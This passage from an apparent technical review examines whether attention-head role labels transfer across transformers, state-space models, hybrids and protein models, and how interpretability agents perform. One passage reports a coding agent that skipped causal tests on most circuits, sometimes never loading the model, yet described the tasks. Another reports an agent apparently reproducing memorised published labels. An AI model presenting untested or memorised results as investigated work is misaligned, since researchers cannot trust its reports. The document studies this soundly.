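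The evidence for how the pair gets into the state is strong, because the effects were large and held at every distance tested, from 8 to 128 tokens. The experiments didn't trace how the second A selects the right pair from everything else in the state, and they covered only one small model.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, found the same delay in models they trained themselves. The models read pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and, given C, had to answer 3. The researchers corrupted the key (here C), then restored the original vector at one position in the input to the second layer. The table gives the average probability of the right answer in the largest models. Based is an architecture that alternates convolutions with linear attention, which omits the softmax and needs less compute than standard attention.

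| | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 100% | 98.5% | 90.3% |
| Key corrupted | 4.8% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Restored at the value ("3") | 100% | 98.5% | 5.4% |
| Restored at the final query | 4.3% | 7.1% | 90.3% |

The transformer and Based store the key-value pair at the value token and retrieve it in the second layer. Mamba moves the answer to the query token in the first layer. Arora and colleagues found that in nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task, that layer's convolution moved the key's information to the token after the value.

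Mamba failed at this task without the convolution. On a harder task, in which the key and value need not be adjacent, it learned without the convolution and stored the key-value pair at the value, as a transformer does. So the mechanism depends on the task and the available components as well as the architecture.

### Retrieval in larger state-space models

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked for roles in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. Llamba-8B uses Mamba-2, which groups its channels into heads that have no softmax attention.

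They found two roles in all three models. Gather heads condense a segment, such as one answer to a multiple-choice question, into its last token. At the end of the prompt, aggregate heads then pick out the relevant segment. Lieberum and colleagues had described similar pairs in Chinchilla as content gatherers and correct-letter heads.

Bick and colleagues identified the heads by ablation, after pruning each model to the layers it needed for multiple-choice questions. They then restricted the remaining heads so that they could only gather within a segment or aggregate from its last token. Accuracy stayed the same, which is good evidence for the labels. In the pruned Llama, removing either of two heads lowered accuracy from 66% to about 25%, chance level. That figure exaggerates their importance in the full model, because pruning had removed possible backups. When the full model had to look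 up one of 20 key-value pairs, removing the gather head lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%.

The number of aggregate heads varies by model. The pruned Llama needs one to reach 98% of its score, Llamba needs two to reach 95%, and Falcon-Mamba needs four to reach 86%. A test that removed only the top head would therefore understate the role in the state-space models.

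Llamba is weak evidence that the roles arise independently, and Falcon-Mamba is stronger evidence. Llamba's developers trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's.

Arora and colleagues found that Mamba retrieves within one layer. Bick and colleagues disagree, and attribute the difference to the earlier study's use of shallow models on synthetic tasks. That explanation is plausible, but the two results don't strictly conflict. A large model could form simple pairs within one layer and still use two layers to condense and compare whole answers.

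### Hybrids divide the work

Many newer models combine recurrent layers with ordinary attention layers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, and the rest use full attention. A classifier that needs attention weights can examine only the full-attention layers.

A classifier of attention-head roles would probably still find the heads that retrieve information from the text in hybrid models. In the hybrid Zamba2-7B, Bick and colleagues disabled aggregation in nine attention heads, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on tests of general knowledge barely changed. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off all attention in three hybrids while the models generated their answers. The models could no longer find a sentence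 hidden in a long text, even when the prompt repeated the text and question.

Michalak and Abreu's experiment shows that attention is necessary for retrieval, but not that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to it, as they conclude. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that linear attention in hybrids constructs the query that softmax attention then uses for the lookup. The result held for both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, and larger models spread the work over several blocks. Switching off softmax attention would break retrieval in these models too, even though the linear attention contributes to it.

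Some roles, such as S-inhibition, are defined by their effect on other heads. In a hybrid model, a linear-attention layer could have that effect, and a search limited to softmax heads would miss it.

Role scores can also help decide which attention heads to keep in a hybrid model. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, ranked the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much removing each one hurt key-value lookup. They kept the top ten, replaced the rest with recurrent components and retrained the model to imitate the original. The hybrid reached 95% of the original's average score on retrieval-heavy tasks, compared with 49% when they kept no heads. Keeping 20 to 40 heads made little difference beyond that. A causal score from one artificial task therefore identified heads that remained useful after the other heads were replaced.

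### Which signatures need attention

Attention weights don't exist in a pure state-space model, but Bick and colleagues point out that both designs mix tokens by multiplying them by a matrix. For a state-space layer, writing out the update over several steps gives the weight of token $j$ in the output at a later token $t$:

$$M_{tj}=C_t\,A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\,B_j$$

This measures how much of token $j$'s contribution remains at $t$ and is read out there. It resembles an attention weight, but it can be negative, and the weights for one token need not add up to 1. A cutoff chosen for attention weights therefore has no clear meaning here. Bick and colleagues' maps of Mamba models were also smoother than Llama's, with more weight on neighbouring tokens.

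The convolution causes another problem because each input $x_j$ already contains information about earlier tokens. In the circuit that Wang, Ge and colleagues traced, the pair A B enters the state one token after B. The standard induction score measures attention to B, so it would probably miss the circuit in this matrix unless the researcher shifted the target by one position.

| Signature | Pure state-space model | Hybrid |
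|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention weights | Not available | Attention layers only |
| Attention-like weights from the recurrence | Available, on a different scale | Recurrent layers only |
| Gate activity and recurrent states | Available | Recurrent layers only |
| Feature activations | Available after training autoencoders | Available after training autoencoders |
| Effects of ablation and patching | Available | Available |

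Weight-based scores such as MAPS can't be applied directly either. They rely on a single OV matrix that maps input to output, whereas a token in Mamba also passes through a convolution, nonlinear functions and a gate.

Signatures specific to state-space models have the same weakness as attention scores. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) studied the "state sink", Mamba's counterpart to the attention sink. In some heads or channels, the gate that controls how strongly each token writes to the state is unusually active at the start of a text or at line breaks. By this measure, about 5% of heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 specialise in the start of the text, and removing them does a lot of damage.

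However, a second set of heads, chosen for the highest gate activity at the same token, did at least as much damage. The two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. Changing the gate signal raised the loss by at most 0.16, while suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. The heads identified by the signature therefore matter, but apparently not because of the activity it measures. In Mamba-1, where the units are single channels, the signature tracked causal importance more closely.

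*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) measures induction by how similar Mamba's recurrent states are at matching positions in a repeated sequence. That test is too easy to pass, since two states may be similar just because the model has processed the same few tokens. To show induction, it would need a comparison between these states and states after the same tokens in sequences that don't repeat, and a check that the model copies the next token.

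### Induction in protein models

Protein language models have attention heads but are trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually written as a string of letters, and many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice. *Induction Meets Biology* studies how ESM-3 and ESM-C, which read in both directions, use the second copy of such a segment to fill in a hidden letter.

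Induction heads attend to different positions in text models and protein models because the models predict different things. A text model predicts the next token, so when a token A appears a second time, the induction head attends to the token after the first A. A protein model predicts a hidden letter, so the head attends from the hidden position to the aligned position in the other copy of the repeated sequence, which may come earlier or later.

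The copies also don't have to be identical. For example, if they are PYTSAVTQTR and PYRAAVTQTR and the model has to fill in the first copy's A, matching only the previous letter would fail, because that letter is S in the first copy and A in the second. The head needs information about a longer stretch on one or both sides of the missing letter.

*Induction Meets Biology* therefore defines a new induction score, the average of two parts. The matching part is the attention between aligned positions in the two copies. The copying part measures how strongly the head promotes whichever letter it attends to most from the hidden position. Olsson and colleagues require both properties, but a head that copied perfectly from the wrong place could still score about 0.5 on this average.

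The researchers used this score and several others to cluster the heads in each model's circuit.

| Cluster | ESM-3 | Mean induction score | ESM-C | Mean induction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed relative position | 99 heads | 0.03 | 62 heads | 0.03 |
| Biased towards certain amino acids | 43 heads | 0.05 | 28 heads | 0.04 |
| Induction | 7 heads | 0.65 | 12 heads | 0.49 |

The large gap in score between induction heads and other heads suggests that the same score works in both models. But a cutoff of 0.5 chosen on ESM-3 could miss many of ESM-C's induction heads. The relative-position heads resemble the previous-token heads of text models, while the amino-acid heads reflect the protein data.

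The causal tests only partly match those used on text. The researchers estimated each component's importance from gradients, using pairs of sequences in which they had altered the other copy of the repeat. They then kept the most important components and replaced the activity of the rest. Keeping about 17% of ESM-3's components and 25% of ESM-C's was enough to preserve 85% of performance. When the researchers converted each group's output into predictions, they found that induction heads were the first to promote the right letter, in the middle layers.

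These tests support the circuit as a whole and show that the induction heads push the model towards the right answer. The paper doesn't remove only the induction heads and compare the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers, so we can't tell how far other heads could replace them. It also selects examples that the models handle well.

A further experiment links the heads to the models' failures. The researchers gradually altered one copy of a repeat while keeping the letter the model needed. For repeats of 10 letters, the estimated contribution of the induction heads dropped sharply after 30 to 40% of the letters had changed. For repeats of 30 letters, the drop came only after 75 to 80% had changed. ESM-3 was also more accurate on longer altered repeats. When 25 to 50% of the letters differed, it filled in 45% of hidden letters correctly in repeats of up to 10 letters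 and 96% in repeats of more than 25.

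## What failed transfer means for automated interpretability

If role labels carried over reliably, researchers could work out what the attention heads do in a few small models, train a classifier on the results, and label the heads in every new model in minutes. Anyone studying a new model could then start from a list of its heads and their roles.

Something like this already works when the new model is the old one after a little more training. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* followed a 124-million-parameter model whose training switched from one web-text collection to another. The same five heads passed the 50× induction cutoff before and after about 0.5 billion tokens of the new text. Labelling a different model is much harder, partly because heads with any particular role are rare.

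### Why modest error rates spoil the labels

Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, and 10 of them have the role we want. A classifier finds 90% of those 10 and wrongly labels 5% of the other 1,014. It therefore gives 9 correct labels and about 51 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of its labels that are correct, is only 15%. In general,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of heads that have the role, $r$ is the recall (the share of those heads that the classifier finds), and $f$ is the false-positive rate. When $\pi$ is about 1%, $f$ matters far more than $r$.

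| False-positive rate | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 51 | 15% |
| 1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.5% | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Overall accuracy hides the problem, since the classifier with a 5% false-positive rate is right about 95% of all heads.

The problem gets worse if a larger model has more heads in total but no more heads with the role. Elhelo and Geva count 14 name-copying heads among the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1 70B. A classifier with the same error rates would find about 13 of them and mislabel 255 other heads, for a precision of 5%.

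Using several classifiers also adds errors. If there are seven roles, as in the IOI circuit, and the classifiers' errors are independent, about 30% of the heads with none of the roles would still get at least one label. If an explanation needs one head from each of three lists, each with 15% precision, the chance of picking three correct heads at random is about 0.3%.

A false-positive rate of 5% is not a pessimistic assumption. Pinier and colleagues' novelty template matched almost half of all heads. In GPT-2 small, the weight-based MAPS score labelled 24 heads as name copiers, but only nine of them are known name-movers or backup name-movers. Some of the other 15 may copy names in other contexts, but they would still be false positives in a search for the IOI circuit.

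### What a second stage of ablation restores

The obvious remedy is to ablate each of the roughly 60 labelled heads and keep those whose removal hurts the task. Suppose 80% of the correctly labelled heads pass this test, with some failing because backup heads take over, and 5% of the mislabelled heads also pass. About seven correct labels and two or three wrong ones remain, so precision rises from 15% to 74%. If 20% of the mislabelled heads pass because they affect the task in some other way, precision is only 42%. Recall falls to 72% in both cases because ablation rejects some correctly labelled heads and can't recover those the classifier missed.

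Ablating 60 heads takes 60 runs over a set of prompts, plus one run of the intact model. Ablating every head would take 1,024 runs. The saving hardly matters for small models. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and finished the whole analysis on a laptop processor in under four minutes.

That study also got 1,000 random control sets without any extra runs, by averaging single-head effects it had already measured. A researcher who has ablated only a shortlist has to ablate some unlisted heads to get controls. For a shortlist of 60 heads, adding one control head from the same layer for each would double the number of runs to 120. Averages of single-head effects can't reveal backup heads. Ablating pairs could, but 60 heads make 1,770 pairs, which is more runs than ablating every head in the model once.

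A looser filter misses fewer heads but leaves more to test. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* recommends a 2× cutoff for shortlisting, which keeps 21 to 38% of heads, or 215 to 389 in a model with 1,024. The paper reports that this catches every head scoring at least 10×, but any such head passes a 2× cutoff by definition, so this isn't evidence of good recall. The filter would still miss low-scoring heads that the task needs, such as the OLMoE head whose induction score never rose above 1×.

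Researchers can also find important heads without a role classifier or a separate run for every head. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to look for a small set of critical heads. Quirke tried a version with 256 runs, switching off a different random set of 32 heads in each, and then solved for the few heads that best explained the results. This recovered the most important head for arithmetic in Qwen and for digits in Llama, but it didn't recover all of the five-head sets. Testing a shortlist of 60 heads still takes fewer runs, but the reduction is about fourfold compared with this method, rather than 17-fold compared with testing every head.

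All of this assumes that the code removes the intended head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found an error in existing code that would be easy to repeat in an automated system. The code set a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output to zero after the output matrix had mixed the heads together, so each slice contained part of every head's output. The effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

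### Agents that study each component

A language model could also investigate each component as a human researcher would, without a fixed classifier. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 small transformers with known circuits. A compiler had turned short programs, such as one that counts or sorts tokens, into transformers, and other researchers had then trained more natural-looking networks to follow the same internal steps. Khan and colleagues used the programs, which show what each component does, to assign one of five roles to each of 163 components.

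| Role | Type of component | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | Transforms the value at each position separately | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP | Detects a property of the current token | 15 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Router | Attention head | Moves content from one position to another | 11 |

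The HyVE agent examines a component's activations and attention, proposes a role in its own words, then writes and runs code for a causal test, such as patching. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another, up to three in total. It receives the list of five roles only after it has studied every component in the circuit.

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. They also tried three of those models on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers.

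| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 79% | 74% | 76% | 67% |
| Correct description of the circuit's task | 75% | 63% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 93% | 52% | 80% | 62% |
| Correct descriptions in Llama-3-8B | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – |

The accuracy on roles is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that called every MLP block a mapper and every head an aggregator would be right 64% of the time. The rule would be right about 74% of heads, which have only two possible roles here. The overall figures don't show whether the agents did better than that on heads.

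The benchmark also avoids the base-rate problem, because the agent receives only components that belong to the circuit and never has to pick out ten heads from a thousand. The Llama circuit tests this slightly better, since Khan and colleagues deliberately included four components that seem important but aren't needed. Claude and GPT-5.4 generally recognised these. Gemini often mistook a correlation with the answer for a cause and got seven of the ten descriptions wrong, although it had been the best at describing the tasks of the artificial circuits. So an agent's accuracy may not transfer from artificial models to real ones either.

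The Llama study also shows an advantage of agents over fixed classifiers. Claude first guessed that one head carried the third number to the end of the prompt, but removing the head had no effect. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with two others, and accuracy dropped further. A fixed rule that kept only heads with a large individual effect would have discarded this one.

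Agents may skip such tests unless the procedure requires them. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the tasks as well as HyVE did but ran a causal test on only 15 circuits, and in four cases it never loaded the model. A correct description is therefore weak evidence that an agent has tested anything.

Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The three commercial models cost between $0.21 and $0.91 per component. At those rates, studying 1,024 heads would cost roughly $210 to $930, excluding the compute for running the model under study, but real models would probably need longer investigations.

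### Published circuits as an answer key

Khan and colleagues left IOI out of their benchmark because a language model might remember the published answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that this risk is real. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, including IOI in GPT-2 small, and compared its explanations with those of the original researchers. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component and did fairly well, but no better than a version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and answered in a single response.

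When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit, it listed the head numbers and their roles from memory, with a few mistakes. GPT-5, which judged the agent's answers, had also memorised parts of the circuit. The memorisation wasn't obvious from the agent's work, which didn't mention recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still got some heads wrong.

Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with randomly shuffled ones to find out how much it relied on memory. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the results were shuffled, so the agent was using the evidence. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the agent was relying on memory or that the real results were still recognisable.

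In any transfer test that uses GPT-2 labels, an agent can reproduce published labels from its training data. A hand-written score can't do this, but the people who choose its threshold usually know the labels too. One partial fix for agents would be to renumber the heads within each layer before the test, which doesn't change what the model computes. An agent could then no longer match head 9.9 to its published label, although it could still use the published finding that IOI circuits tend to contain name-movers. Retrained copies of GPT-2 small would be better, because their circuits may differ from the original's.

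Published labels can also be wrong or too broad. Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 in Pythia 160M a previous-token head, but Haklay and colleagues found that on 150 ordinary passages it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. In LLaMA-7B, earlier researchers labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they find the object in a given box and pass it on. Haklay and colleagues checked whether each head attended to the right object, avoided promoting wrong ones and helped the correct answer. Some of the heads did not behave this way. If two of ten labelled heads don't have the role, a perfect classifier's measured recall would be 80%.

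Haklay and colleagues suggest an evaluation that needs no published labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swap the QK weights and the OV weights separately and define the distance between two heads as

$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{JSD_{QK}}+\sqrt{JSD_{OV}}\right)$$

where each $JSD$ (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much that swap changes the prediction of the next token. They then scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1 by whether heads were closer to their own group than to others. The published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The published roles are therefore clearly better than chance, but many heads don't fall neatly into one group.

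The swap test can't measure transfer directly because two models represent information in different directions, so a head from one wouldn't work in the other. The test also shows which heads are alike but not what they do. But once researchers have confirmed one head's role in a new model, they could use the test to extend that label to similar heads in the same model.

### A sound test of transfer

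A good test would hold out several whole models, and preferably whole families. If heads from the same model appear in both training and testing, a classifier can learn that model's peculiarities and still score well. One held-out model is too few. If it has ten heads with the role and the classifier finds nine, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 56% to almost 100%. Finding 90 of 100 such heads across ten models would narrow the interval to roughly 82 to 95%, or somewhat wider if results vary a lot between models.

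Researchers who don't know the classifier's output should establish the correct labels by ablation in the held-out model. They have to test every head, including those the classifier rejected. In the earlier example, the classifier misses one true head among the about 964 it rejected, and a random sample of 100 of those would have a 10% chance of including it. Evaluating a classifier therefore takes much more work than using it.

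Quirke's failed transfers show that ablation alone isn't enough, so the test also needs evidence of what each head reads and writes. Quirke recommends stating the evidence for every role claim. The label "attends to the induction target, and its removal hurts copying" is clumsier than "induction head", but researchers can check it in another model.

The thresholds have to stay fixed, along with everything that affects them, such as the prompt length. If a score needs rescaling for a larger model, the rescaling rule should also be fixed beforehand. Measuring attention at several positions would help. When *Spectral Probe-Circuits* measured attention at the end of the sequence in the 124-million-parameter model, it labelled 23 heads as attending to the current or previous token, but only 18 of them kept that label at all five positions tested.

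Matched-random controls are essential even when an effect looks consistent. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that removing a set of ten heads weakened both models' preference for grammatical sentences in all eight languages tested. Removing ten random heads from the same layers had an effect of similar size.

The number and type of controls can also change the result. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared sets of heads in a vision-language model with 20 random sets from the same layers, and with 20 more that also attended to the image by a similar amount. One set did better than all 20 attention-matched controls, but not better than all 20 controls matched only by layer. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.05, so the study used 250 draws for two of its comparisons. Even many draws may not help when testing heads in the first layer.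 Xu warns that removing almost any five of these heads can do serious damage, so the test should also measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text.

Evaluations should report results separately for each role. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of 50 previous-token heads but none of five S-inhibition heads, which are harder to find by other means. Its overall recall would still be 86%.

Finally, the classifier should beat a baseline that uses only each head's depth in the model. If all ten induction heads in a 1,024-head model are in one quarter of the layers, labelling every head in those layers as an induction head finds all ten with a precision of 4%, about four times that of random guessing. A classifier with 15% precision is therefore about 15 times as precise as random guessing, but only about four times as precise as the depth baseline.

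No published test of a learned role classifier seems to meet all these conditions.

### Ways to respond, and what they give up

The most cautious response is to use classifiers only to make shortlists and to verify every model separately. The evidence supports this best, since in Xu's three-model comparison a different kind of head mattered most for IOI in each model. But it gives up the main benefit of transfer, which was doing the hard work only once. The shortlist also limits what researchers can find, because heads that do the same job in a new model with an unfamiliar attention pattern are left off it and never ablated. Agents could reduce the work of verification, provided that someone checks that their tests are valid.

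A more ambitious response is to classify parts of a head instead of the whole head. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) breaks each head's weights into directions and automatically describes the three strongest for every head in Llama 3.2-1B. It scores each description by how well it predicts which pieces of text activate the direction, and it finds heads with several different interpretations. This suits heads with more than one role, but it turns 512 heads into at least 1,536 directions to describe, and someone still has to match them between models. Descriptions based on the text that activates a direction also give little information about what the head does with that text.

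Researchers could describe groups of heads instead of individual ones. In GPT-2 Medium, where induction depends on a group of 47 linked heads, one label for the group would be more useful than separate labels for the five strongest. But a group label is less precise and can hide heads that work against each other.

Developers could also train models whose heads are easier to compare. Bali and colleagues found that weight decay makes attention patterns more similar between retrained copies of a model. Only developers can use this method, and it can't help with existing models. Weight decay is already common in the training of large models, so it isn't sufficient. Nobody has shown that it makes heads' roles, as opposed to their attention patterns, more stable.

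### How far the tests are from frontier models

The largest models in the two agent studies have 7 and 8 billion parameters. Xu compared model families using models with about 1 billion active parameters. A few studies have labelled heads in models with 70 billion parameters, but mostly without checking individual heads by ablation. Luger and colleagues studied a commercial model, Claude Haiku 3.5, but didn't measure a classifier's error rate.

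Frontier models may also differ in ways that matter more than size. None of Quirke's models, for example, was trained specifically for reasoning. Some frontier models may be hybrids, in which an attention-based classifier can examine only some of the layers. Outside researchers usually can't check, because ablation requires access to a model's internal activations, which most frontier developers don't provide.

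Newer systems have also replaced all the language models that Haklay, Khan and their colleagues used as agents, so their results probably understate what agents can now do. In Kundu's study, for example, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reliably found induction heads from weights alone, though only in very small networks. Developers could run the full test on their own frontier models. They could keep the head numbers private and still publish recall and false-positive rates for each role, so that outside researchers could redo the base-rate calculation with real figures.
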